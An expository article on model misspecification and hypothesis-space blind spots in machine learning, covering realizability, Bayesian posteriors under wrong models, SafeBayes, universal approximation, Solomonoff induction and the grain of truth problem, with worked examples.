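# Hypothesis-space blind spots in machine learning and how they are detected

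## What is a hypothesis space, and how can the true rule be missing from it?

A machine learning program, or learner, takes in examples and returns a rule for predicting new cases. It picks that rule from a set of candidates called its hypothesis space. A learner that fits straight lines can return only a straight line, however much the data curve. The true rule, which is the process that generates the data, may not be among the candidates. If it is missing, the learner has a blind spot. It returns the least bad of the wrong rules, and more examples only make it more certain to choose that rule. Statisticians have long studied this problem, which they call model misspecification. It also arises in AI systems that do science and in the teams that build AI systems, because the explanations a team is willing to test are a hypothesis space too.

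### The basic terms

Blockeel's encyclopedia entry *Hypothesis space* defines the space as the set of all hypotheses that a learner might return. The learner's description language usually determines this set. For example, if the learner writes its rules as polynomials, the space is the set of polynomials. The user can narrow it further, perhaps without thinking of it as a restriction. Decision trees (flow charts of yes/no questions) can express any yes/no function of yes/no inputs, but requiring at least two training examples at the end of every branch excludes some trees. Here, a rule counts as inside the space if some setting of the learner's adjustable parts expresses it, even if training never reaches that setting.

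Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another that fits the data equally well. Gordon and desJardins quote Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than agreement with the examples. For example, infinitely many wiggly curves also pass through three points on a straight line, so a learner that returns the line has a bias toward simple shapes.

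A problem is realizable if its true rule lies in the hypothesis space. For example, learning "both inputs are yes" is realizable for a learner that can express "and". A statistical model is misspecified if none of its settings matches the true rule. In *A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification*, Kato, Tax and Loog (2023) give a common case in which the random scatter in the data has heavy tails, meaning extreme values turn up fairly often, but the model assumes the thin-tailed bell curve. The fitted distribution then stays wrong even with infinite data. They add that misspecification "always exists" because every model simplifies, so the practical concern is how much the missing part harms the results.

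Two more terms describe the error that results when the true rule is missing. The best-in-class model is the candidate with the lowest error on the whole population of cases, and the class risk is that error. Suppose the true rule is y = x², the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner fits straight lines. The best-in-class model is the line y = x − 1/6, and the class risk is an average squared error of 1/180. A million more data points will bring the learner closer to that line, but its error on the population will never fall below 1/180.

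### A learner that cannot express "exactly one"

In a small example, a learner receives two inputs, each yes (1) or no (0). It may use only conjunctions, which are rules that join conditions with "and", such as "the first input is yes and the second is no". A conjunction may also mention just one input, or neither, which gives "always yes". A self-contradictory conjunction gives "always no". The learner therefore has ten candidate rules, and none of them matches the true rule, "exactly one input is yes".

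| Rule | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | Inputs it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *True rule: exactly one yes* | no | yes | yes | no | |
| Always yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| Always no | no | no | no | no | 2 |
| First is yes | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| First is no | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Second is yes | no | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Second is no | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
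| Both are yes | no | no | no | yes | 3 |
| Both are no | yes | no | no | no | 3 |
| First yes, second no | no | no | yes | no | 1 |
| First no, second yes | no | yes | no | no | 1 |

A strict learner discards every candidate that disagrees with any example. The example (0,1) yes leaves four: "always yes", "first is no", "second is yes" and "first no, second yes". The example (1,0) yes removes all of these except "always yes". That rule is wrong on (0,0) and (1,1), but the learner appears to be doing well, because two examples have narrowed ten candidates to one, and the remaining candidate gives a definite answer for every input. When (0,0) then arrives with the label no, the learner discards "always yes" and has no candidates left.

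This strict procedure, candidate elimination, has a single inductive bias, the assumption that the target rule is in the space (Riddle, 1999, course notes). An empty list contradicts that assumption, so in principle it signals that the true rule is missing. But the list can also end up empty for minor reasons. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out in *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning* that one misclassified example is enough to throw off the whole system.

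Real data contain mistakes, so practical learners tolerate some disagreement and return the candidate with the fewest errors. If all four inputs are equally common, two candidates, "first yes, second no" and its mirror image, tie for best. The former is right on three inputs and always wrong on (0,1), so if the learner returns it, the error rate is 25% on both the training data and fresh data. The standard check for overfitting looks for a gap between these two rates, so it doesn't detect the problem. The output also has the same form as a correct answer. A learner that tolerates bad labels therefore lacks the one signal the strict version gave that the true rule was missing.

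Shalev-Shwartz, in *General Learning Model and Bias-Complexity tradeoff*, introduces realizability, the assumption that some member of the space generated the labels, and then drops it. Ben David (2024) states that, under this assumption, if a finite space has |H| candidates and the learner sees more than log(|H|/δ)/ε examples, any rule that fits the examples best has an error below ε with probability above 1 − δ. With ten conjunctions as candidates, 53 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. When the true rule is "exactly one", which is not a conjunction, every conjunction has an error of at least 25%, however many examples the learner sees.

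### Three ways to miss a rule

The rule "exactly one" is missing from the conjunctions because their language cannot express it. This is the simplest way for a rule to be missing, and it can cause damage. Kato and colleagues describe a car approaching a fork, where a sensible prediction of where to steer has two peaks, one left and one right. A model that can only output a single bell curve centers it between the peaks, so the car drives into the gap between the roads. When a language cannot express a rule, the fix is to use a richer language.

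A learner can also be able to express a rule but give it zero prior weight. A Bayesian learner gives each candidate rule a starting weight, its prior probability. After each observation, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate had assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. A candidate that starts at zero therefore stays at zero whatever the data show. If that candidate is the true rule, the weight goes to the wrong candidates that come closest to it. This happens easily. For example, an analyst who restricts the prior on a drug's effect to positive values has ruled out harm, even though the formula could describe it.

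A starting weight of zero differs in kind from a small one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, considers a learner that predicts with the weighted mixture of its candidates, and scores it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each outcome. On any sequence of data, the learner's total loss exceeds that of candidate i by at most −log w(i), where w(i) is the candidate's starting weight. The bound holds because the mixture contains candidate i with weight w(i), so it gives any sequence at least w(i) times the probability that the candidate gives it. With a starting weight of one in a million, the learner therefore loses at most about 20 bits more than the candidate, however long the sequence. A weight of zero makes the bound infinite, which removes the guarantee. Giving the candidate a positive weight would restore the guarantee, and this is easy to do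 once someone has thought of it.

The remaining possibility is that the space contains the rule, with no prior against it, but the search doesn't find it. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. With standard training, it got under 1% of the products right. They then trained the same architecture with the intermediate steps written out, and gradually removed those steps until only the question and the answer remained. That model got 100% right, which shows that weights that can do the multiplication exist, but standard training does not find them.

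The failing model did about as badly on its training examples as on new ones, so a lack of data doesn't explain the failure. It learned the digits at both ends of the product, but its error on the middle digits stopped falling. The researchers interpreted this as a local optimum, a point from which no small change helps. A model with twelve layers instead of two failed in the same way, so a lack of layers doesn't explain the failure either. The small model reached 99% accuracy when an extra training signal rewarded it for tracking the running sum.

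Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, agrees that transformers have the capacity to multiply numbers of a fixed length, but disputes Bai and colleagues' view that the obstacle is the difficulty of linking distant digits. Wei lays the digit products out on a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighboring cells. A network with 321 parameters, trained on numbers of two to six bits, then multiplied correctly at every length tested, up to 4,096 bits. Whether training reaches a rule therefore depends on how the problem is presented as well as on the model. The rule for multiplying four-digit numbers also differs from the rule for multiplying numbers of any length, which a transformer of fixed depth may be unable to express at all.

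A learner returns something wrong both when it fails to reach a rule that the model can express and when the model cannot express the rule at all. Telling these cases apart usually requires a setting of the same model that works, which Bai and colleagues supplied.

### Why every learner needs a bias

A learner that considers every possible rule is certain to include the true one. Two yes/no inputs allow only sixteen rules, and the examples (0,1) yes, (1,0) yes and (0,0) no rule out all but two of them, "exactly one is yes" and "at least one is yes". The true rule is one of these, but they disagree about (1,1), the only input the learner has not seen, so the data cannot show which is right. Unlike the conjunction learner, which generalized wrongly, this learner does not generalize at all.

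The no-free-lunch theorems extend the point to any number of inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal that differ in three yes/no features, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible combinations of answers, and whatever the learner predicts, it is right about both kinds in one combination, one kind in two combinations, and neither kind in the fourth. Every learner therefore averages 50% accuracy across the four combinations. Wolpert and Schaffer proved general versions of this in the 1990s, and Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

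Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion, and I think they are right in substance. Counting all the combinations equally means assuming that past bowls carry no information about future ones, and nobody could learn anything if that were true.

They keep a weaker claim, which needs no averaging, that every learner working from data alone does badly on some task where another learner does well. In the textbook version they cite, the sample covers at most half of the possible inputs, and the first learner's expected error exceeds 1/4 while the second learner's is zero.

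The argument shows that a learner needs a bias, but not that the bias must exclude any rules. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for keeping every candidate and ranking them, for instance by fitting a fifteenth-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. On three test problems, this did as well as or better than both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalized fifteenth-order one at every sample size. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, add that real data have far more structure than the average case in the no-free-lunch theorems, so one flexible learner that favors simple rules can work well in many fields. Sterkenburg replies that any method a computer can run still makes restrictive assumptions. On a finite sample, the two positions are closer than they sound, because a heavy enough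 penalty on a rule has much the same effect as excluding it.

### Splitting the error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide a learner's error in a way that shows what a missing rule contributes. Let E(f) be the error of a rule f on the whole population. Four rules matter: f\*, the best possible predictor of any kind; f_F, the best-in-class model in the family F; f_n, the candidate that fits the n training examples best; and f̃, the one that the search actually returns. Then, averaged over possible training sets,

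E(f̃) − E(f\*) = [E(f_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃) − E(f_n)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the learner to F. The second is the estimation error, which comes from using a sample in place of the population. The third is the optimization error, which comes from an imperfect search. A larger family lowers the approximation error and tends to raise the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error but do not change the approximation error, so more data cannot make up for a true rule that F cannot express. A true rule with zero prior weight has the same effect, since the learner in practice chooses from a family without it. If the true rule is in F but the search fails to find it, the resulting error is optimization error.

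For the conjunction learner, the approximation error is 25 points and the other two terms shrink to zero. Nearly all of the multiplication model's error is optimization error. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example with a good deal of both kinds of error. The task is to separate a ring of points from the disk inside it with one straight cut. Distance from the center would separate them perfectly, but the best cut that an exhaustive search found was right 74% of the time, so the restriction to straight cuts adds about 26 points of error. Gradient descent, the usual method of training by small steps, reached only 50%, because the updates from points on opposite sides canceled and the weights shrank almost to zero. The other 24 points may not strictly be optimization error, since gradient descent usually minimizes a smooth stand-in for the count of mistakes, and near-zero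 weights may well be the minimum of that stand-in.

Müller, Luo and Barber (2025) explain in *Are all models wrong?* that if a disappointing model is far from the best in its class, more data may help, but if it is already close to the best, the class itself has to change. Choosing between these options requires an estimate of the class risk, which is much harder to get than the error of the fitted model.

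### What a blind spot is not

Random noise can produce the same error rate as a blind spot. Suppose the true rule is "first yes, second no" and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. The conjunction learner returns that rule with an error rate of 25%, just as it did when the true rule was "exactly one". But now nothing is missing from the hypothesis space, because no rule of any kind could do better. The difference is that noise spreads the errors over all four inputs, whereas with the missing rule they all fall on (0,1).

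Having too little data is a different problem from having a hypothesis space that lacks the true rule. After the single example (0,1) yes, four conjunctions still fit, and if the true rule is one of them, further examples will pick it out. Researchers often measure this kind of uncertainty by training several copies of a model and checking how much they disagree. Kato and colleagues observe that the copies all come from the same hypothesis space, so their disagreement does not include the error they share. Terminology also varies, with some authors counting misspecification as part of the uncertainty that more knowledge could reduce and others leaving it out.

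A known gap in the training data is not a blind spot either. Suppose the learner has seen only (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), all labeled no. Two conjunctions fit these examples, "always no" and "both are yes", and they differ only on the missing input, (1,1). Comparing them shows which example to collect. People also use "blind spot" for a region of inputs on which a model is confidently wrong, and a gap like this can become a blind spot in that sense if the learner returns only one of the conjunctions and nobody remembers that (1,1) was never in the data.

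## What does a learner conclude when the true rule is missing?

A Bayesian learner returns a probability for every candidate on its list, so one might expect all of these probabilities to fall when every candidate is false. Bayes' rule makes that impossible. If candidate i starts with weight w(i) and gives the observed data the probability p_i(data), then its probability after the data, its posterior probability, is

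P(i | data) = w(i) p_i(data) / Σ_j w(j) p_j(data).

The sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule covers only the candidates on the list. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one, however badly the candidates fit the data. If every candidate made the data a thousand times less probable, the factor would cancel and the posterior would not change. The posterior therefore measures only how the candidates compare with one another, and a posterior probability of 99% assumes that one of them is true.

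### A fair coin and two wrong candidates

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 200 times and gets 100 heads. The learner considers only two possible probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.6, and gives them equal starting weights. Under 0.3, the sequence has probability 0.3^100 × 0.7^100 = 0.21^100. Under 0.6, it has probability 0.6^100 × 0.4^100 = 0.24^100. The odds for 0.6 are therefore (0.24/0.21)^100, or about 630,000 to 1, so the learner is 99.9998% sure that the probability of heads is 0.6, when it is actually 0.5.

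The same sequence has a probability of 0.25^100 under a fair coin, 59 times its probability under the winning hypothesis. If 0.5 had been on the list with the same starting weight as the others, its posterior probability would have been about 98%. The poor fit is also detectable without adding 0.5 to the list, because a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads should give about 120 heads in 200 tosses, not the 100 observed. A statistical test can detect that mismatch, but Bayes' rule does not include such a test.

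### The closest candidate wins

The winner is the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If P is the true distribution and Q is a candidate, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

This is the average extra log loss from predicting with Q instead of P. It is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the fair coin is 0.020 for the candidate 0.6 and 0.087 for the candidate 0.3. An average toss adds the difference, 0.067, to the log odds for 0.6. Over 200 tosses this adds 13.35, which multiplies the odds by e^13.35, or about 630,000. After 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, the odds would be about 10^29 to 1.

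Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a set of candidates as the data grow. This set depends on the model, the prior and the actual source of the data. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) states the theorem for independent data, where the set consists of the candidates closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to models that no finite list of numbers can describe.

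In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) fitted a straight line to 15, 50 and 250 noisy data points generated from a sine wave. As the number of points grew, the posterior narrowed to a smaller range of lines, although no straight line follows a sine wave.

Berk also showed that the posterior need not settle on one candidate if several are equally close. Suppose the candidates for the fair coin are 0.4 and 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, an excess of 100 heads is not unusual, and it gives odds of more than 10^17 to 1 for 0.6. With enough further tosses, tails will outnumber heads by as much, making the learner just as sure of 0.4, and it will keep switching between the two forever. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional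 Hypothesis Spaces*, notes that ties among three or more candidates are still hard to analyze.

The closest candidate in this sense can be wrong more often than another candidate. Suppose an event happens in 10% of cases, and the candidates put its probability at 0.01% and 60%. Yes/no predictions based on the first candidate would always be "no" and wrong 10% of the time, while those based on the second would always be "yes" and wrong 90% of the time. Yet the second candidate has the lower average log loss, 0.88 against 0.92, so the posterior converges on it. Log loss heavily penalizes a candidate that gives a tiny probability to something that then happens. For the same reason, a single outlier or a small change to the tails of a model can greatly alter which candidate is closest, as Jewson points out in the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026).

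### How poor candidates can beat the best one

Berk's theorem applies only under certain conditions and describes what happens with unlimited data. With realistic amounts of data, the posterior can favor candidates much worse than the best available. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) demonstrated this with linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics.

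In the main experiment, the outcome depends on four inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.1, plus random scatter. The learner chooses among, or averages over, linear models that use up to 50 inputs. All of these models assume that the scatter is the same size everywhere, but in the simulated data a coin flip decides whether each point is an ordinary one, with scatter, or lies exactly at the origin, with none. The hypothesis space still contains the correct relationship between inputs and outcome, and only its description of the scatter is wrong. The points at the origin lie exactly on the correct line, so one would expect them to help.

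The learner put most of its weight on models with far too many inputs. It predicted badly and underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data to do so with 100 available inputs than with 50. In a control experiment where the scatter really was equal everywhere, the learner did very well, and the additional inputs did no harm.

This happens because a Bayesian learner averages the predictions of its candidates, and an average of bad candidates can be closer to the truth than the best single candidate. In the coin example, 0.3 and 0.6, with weights of one third and two thirds, average to exactly 0.5. In the regression, models with different coefficients give different predictions at most points but nearly the same one at the origin, where all the inputs are zero. Averaging many of them gives a prediction that is narrow at the origin and wide elsewhere, which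 imitates the unequal scatter as no single candidate can. The average therefore has a good log loss even though the candidates in it are poor and their coefficients predict the outcome badly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

In one run, after about 90 points, the average had beaten the best single candidate by a margin that had a probability below e^−30 (less than one in ten trillion) if the model and prior were correct. Comparing the two would therefore have clearly revealed the failure.

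It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their setup as "evilly chosen", and the effect shrinks if the easy points lie near the origin instead of exactly on it. Their experiments use a finite number of inputs, so the results suggest but do not prove that a learner with unlimited inputs would never recover. However, Grünwald and van Ommen cite preliminary work in which de Heide found the same pattern in Seattle airport temperatures and London air pollution data.

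### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the probability that each candidate gives the data to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule:

P_η(i | data) ∝ w(i) p_i(data)^η.

With η = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. With η between 0 and 1, each observation counts as a fraction of one. They show that when η is small enough, the result is the same as applying the ordinary rule to an altered set of candidates that includes the truth. No average can then be closer to the truth than the best candidate, so hypercompression cannot occur, but the learner learns more slowly.

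Their method for choosing η, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order and predicts each point from the earlier ones, once for each of a range of learning rates. One version scores each rate by the expected log loss of a single candidate drawn at random from the posterior, which is low only if most of the weight is on good candidates. It doesn't use the log loss of the averaged prediction because hypercompression makes that score misleadingly good. In the regression experiment, SafeBayes soon found the right number of inputs. It needed about twice as much data as it did with a correct model, which is reasonable because half of the points carried little information. According to Grünwald and van Ommen's 2014 report, several standard ways of choosing a model, including the information criteria AIC and BIC, had serious problems with the same data.

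A lower learning rate doesn't supply a missing rule. In the coin example, η = 0.1 cuts the odds for 0.6 from 630,000 to about 3.8, but 2,000 tosses with half heads bring them back to 630,000. Mildner makes the general point that if the posteriors converge, they converge on the same candidates whatever the learning rate. Grünwald and van Ommen, in the *Supplementary material* to their paper, say that the method also cannot help if the prior gives too little weight to the region around the best candidate. They add that the rate SafeBayes picks can depend on the order of the data, and that proofs of its success need fairly restrictive conditions. They also see SafeBayes as a way to detect a wrong model, since a chosen rate well below 1 is a warning sign.

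Lowering the learning rate may also improve predictions only in small samples. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved that changing the learning rate has almost no effect on predictions once the posterior has concentrated near the best candidate. In simulations with learning rates from 0.01 to 100, this was already visible at moderate sample sizes, for both misspecified and correct models. A lower learning rate therefore can't correct overconfident forecasts when the best candidate is itself overconfident. The regression result is consistent with this, because the trouble there arises before the posterior has concentrated.

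The learning rate can also correct the learner's uncertainty about its parameters. Suppose a learner estimates an average and assumes that the data have a variance of 1, when the variance is really 4. Its 95% interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true average only about 67% of the time, however large the sample. A learning rate of 1/4 restores the correct width. But when a model has several parameters, according to Jewson's review, no single learning rate will generally correct the intervals for all of them. Statisticians have proposed many ways of choosing the rate, and some fail even in simple settings. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines a method that chooses the rate by comparing the real data with data simulated from the fitted model, which is called a predictive check. In a standard linear model with unknown variance,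 the rate this method chooses does not depend on the observed data.

A more radical repair changes what counts as a good fit. Jewson describes a way to justify Bayes' rule without assuming that any candidate is true. The posterior is the set of weights q that minimizes

(average log loss of the candidates under q) + D(q‖prior),

where the log loss is the total over the data. On this reading, the weights are a compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior. The user can then replace log loss with another loss, such as one that limits the influence of outliers. The result is called a Gibbs posterior, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes it as a Bayesian counterpart of choosing the candidate with the lowest loss on the data. This can change which candidate wins, so it would help in the example where the winner was wrong 90%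 of the time. But the new loss has no natural scale, and doubling it makes the learner more confident without changing the candidate it favors. The user therefore has to choose a learning rate here too. White and colleagues add that these posteriors also narrow as data accumulate, and can still give poor predictions.

### What the winner's coefficients mean

People often fit a model to learn something from its coefficients or hidden variables, but good predictions don't guarantee that these quantities mean what the user intended. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a quadratic curve. For y = x², the best line is y = x − 1/6 when the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and y = 3x − 13/6 when they lie between 1 and 2. The two lines fit their own ranges equally well, but the slope depends on where the data were sampled, and neither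 1 nor 3 is the "true" effect of x on y.

Hidden variables are harder to judge because they are often named after something real. Steinhardt gives the example of a model that predicts which drinks people buy, using a hidden variable for how much each customer values each drink. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the model has no information about temperature. If another input happens to rise and fall with temperature, the model may attribute temperature's effect to that input. It may also estimate that the drinks' values are closer together, so that choices it can't explain look like noise. Either change can improve the model's predictions while making its estimates of what customers want less accurate. As Steinhardt notes, calling a variable "the utility function" doesn't make it one. The same problem affects systems that infer people's goals from their behavior.

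A misspecified model can still be right about some things. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, the best candidate has exactly the right coefficients because it is wrong only about the scatter. But a user who doesn't know which part of the model is wrong can't tell which coefficients to trust. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), a statistician's working notes, still lists interpreting the parameters of misspecified models as something to understand better.

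Steinhardt proposes judging a parameter value by whether it predicts well in many different situations, including ones that have not occurred. Both lines in the quadratic example would fail this test, since each predicts poorly outside its own range. Steinhardt says it is less clear how to train a model this way, because data from situations that never occurred are usually unavailable.

### What the learner can still guarantee

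A missing true rule is much less of a problem when the learner only needs to predict. Agnostic learning theory does not assume that the true rule is in the hypothesis space. Its basic guarantee is that, with enough examples, a learner that picks the candidate with the fewest errors on those examples will predict almost as well as the best candidate in the space.

For a finite list of |H| candidates, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. The chance that a given candidate's error rate on n independent examples differs from its population error rate by more than ε/2 is at most 2exp(−nε²/2). The chance that this happens to at least one candidate is at most |H| times that bound, which is no more than δ once n reaches 2 log(2|H|/δ)/ε². If it happens to none of them, the population error rate of the learner's choice is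 within ε of the best-in-class model's, because the choice does at least as well on the examples and both models' error rates there are off by at most ε/2.

For the ten conjunctions, 1,199 examples are enough to come within 10 percentage points of the best candidate's error with 95% confidence, even if the true rule is not among them. That is many more than the 53 examples that were enough for an error below 10% when the true rule was a conjunction. If the true rule is "exactly one", the error is guaranteed, with the same confidence, to be at most 35%, which is the class risk of 25% plus the margin of 10%.

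A related theory, PAC-Bayes, gives similar guarantees for learners that spread weight over many candidates. White and colleagues note that it, too, needs no particular model of where the data come from, and that the Gibbs posterior weights the candidates to minimize the theory's upper bound on the error. So one can defend a Gibbs posterior as a way to predict well even if nobody believes any candidate is true.

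The guarantee is enough if new cases come from the same source as the examples, the user wants only predictions, and the class risk is low enough for the purpose. Suppose the drinks shop tends to cut its prices on warm days. A model without temperature will then attribute some of the sales caused by heat to the price cuts. This error does little damage if the shop keeps pricing the same way and only wants to know how many cold drinks to stock. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases, so the best-in-class model can still fail every time on one kind of input, as "first yes, second no" did on (0,1).

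The guarantee no longer applies under new conditions. On inputs between 1 and 2, the average squared error of the line y = x − 1/6 is 241 times as large as on its original range, although another straight line would fit well there. More data from the original range would not reduce this error.

Causal questions raise the same problem, because acting on the answer changes the conditions. If the shop uses the model to predict whether a price cut would raise sales on a cold day, the model will overestimate the effect, because low prices coincided with warm weather in its data. The model can predict past sales better than any other in its class and still be a poor guide to setting prices.

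## Can the space be made so large that nothing is missing?

Enlarging the hypothesis space can add missing rules, but real learners still miss some. Mathematicians have described spaces that can approximate every continuous function as closely as desired, and one that contains every rule a computer could follow. However, no computer can run a learner that uses the whole of the largest space, and training a network finds only some of the rules that the network could express.

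### Approximating every continuous function

A neural network with one hidden layer computes

G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N).

Each of the N terms is one unit, σ is a fixed S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and training adjusts the numbers a, w and b. In 1989, George Cybenko proved that for any continuous function on a bounded box of inputs, some network of this form matches the function to within any chosen tolerance everywhere in the box. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar theorem in the same year, and Hornik later showed that the S shape is not essential. Researchers call these results the universal approximation theorems.

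The case of a single input shows why this works. A large w turns a unit's curve into an almost vertical step, b sets the step's position, and a sets its height. Enough small steps make a staircase that follows any continuous curve. For example, about 50 units can stay within 0.01 of y = x² between 0 and 1. Two units can also express "exactly one input is yes", the rule that the conjunction learner lacked. One unit detects "at least one yes", the other detects "both yes", and the network subtracts the second output from the first.

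The theorems do not limit how large the network may need to be. A staircase with ten cells along each of ten inputs, for example, has ten billion cells. The theorems also do not show that training will find the right weights, and in the multiplication example it did not. They do not cover inputs outside the box either. The staircase for y = x² is flat beyond x = 1, so at x = 2 it gives about 1 instead of 4, and a closer fit between 0 and 1 would not change that.

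### A mixture of every computable rule

A computer program can handle inputs of any length, so a space of programs can include rules, such as long multiplication, that apply to numbers of any size. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a Bayesian learner that considers all programs at once. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes its prior as the result of feeding random coin flips, as a program, to a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the machine outputs it. The flips spell out a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs get more weight. A program can also use later flips as a source of randomness, so the prior includes random processes.

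The guarantee follows from the bound on log loss for any weighted mixture. A rule with a program of ℓ bits has a starting weight of at least 2^−ℓ, so the mixture's total loss exceeds that rule's by at most ℓ bits on any sequence. For a program of 1,000 bits, the excess averages at most a thousandth of a bit per observation over a million observations. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the guarantee is relative to other predictors and requires no assumptions about the world. It therefore holds even if no program generates the data.

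However, no computer can run this learner or any other learner with such a guarantee. Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in the 1960s. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can write a program that runs the predictor at each step and then outputs whichever bit it gave the lower probability. The predictor's loss is then at least one bit per step. The program is a computable rule that predicts the sequence perfectly, so the gap between its total loss and the predictor's keeps growing. Every predictor that a computer can run therefore does badly on some computable rule, which supports Sterkenburg's view that all such methods make restrictive assumptions.

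Solomonoff's guarantee also requires that programs can be listed, so that each one can have a positive weight. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) describes a set of candidates that cannot all be given positive weight. When the data come from outside that set, every Bayesian mixture can do worse than the best candidate by a fixed average amount per observation, although a different kind of predictor avoids this. A Bayesian learner can therefore lose a guarantee when its space is enlarged.

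The guarantee covers predictions but not actions. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's mixture to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the known results on how well AIXI acts all assume that its environment is in the mixture. Without this assumption, nobody knows whether it acts well.

### A learner inside the world it models

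AIXI is also larger than any environment it considers, whereas a real agent is a small part of its environment. Demski and Garrabrant argue that such an agent can't hold a complete model of the world, because the model would have to include the agent in full detail, and that alone would take up the whole agent. Sometimes even a larger agent would fail. They imagine someone mapping the future route of a road. If the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, no map can be accurate.

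A small learner can still have the true rule among its hypotheses, but it may not be able to work out what the rule predicts. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent might know the exact laws of physics and the starting state of the universe and still be unable to work out most of the consequences. The rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can work out every game. This is a problem for a Bayesian learner, which has to know what probability each hypothesis gives to an observation before it can update.

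No computable set of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If a learner treats mathematical facts as data and updates on each new proof, any prior that a computer can calculate will therefore contain no correct hypothesis, and the learner's beliefs can swing wildly as proofs accumulate. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a partial answer called logical induction, which requires only that the learner's beliefs can't be exploited by bettors whose strategies are quick to compute.

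### Learners that model each other

When several learners interact, each has to predict the others. A Bayesian player can learn to predict an opponent if its prior gives some weight to the opponent's actual policy, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. If every player in a repeated game meets this condition and plays a best response to its beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. But the opponent is a Bayesian learner too, and a Bayesian learner's policy is usually more complex than the policies it considers.

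*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these policies is another policy of the same kind, so each player's space contains the other's actual policy (a "grain of truth"). If they also consider tit-for-tat, a sensible policy that copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the space, so the larger space fails to include the players' actual behavior.

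The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of policies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that set. Players can't solve it by simulating each other, because each simulation would have to contain the other endlessly. Leike and colleagues use an oracle from *Reflective Oracles* (2015), which answers whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above p, even if that program consults the oracle itself. For example, a program might query the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes or no at random with equal chances, so the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½. This isn't a contradiction, because the definition allows any answer when the probability equals p.

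Leike and colleagues used this oracle to build a set that contains every computable policy and the best responses for a wide range of priors over the set. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) confirms that a Bayesian agent using the corresponding set of environments has a grain of truth even when other agents are equally powerful. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the oracle from two output symbols to larger alphabets, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) covers agents that also predict their own behavior.

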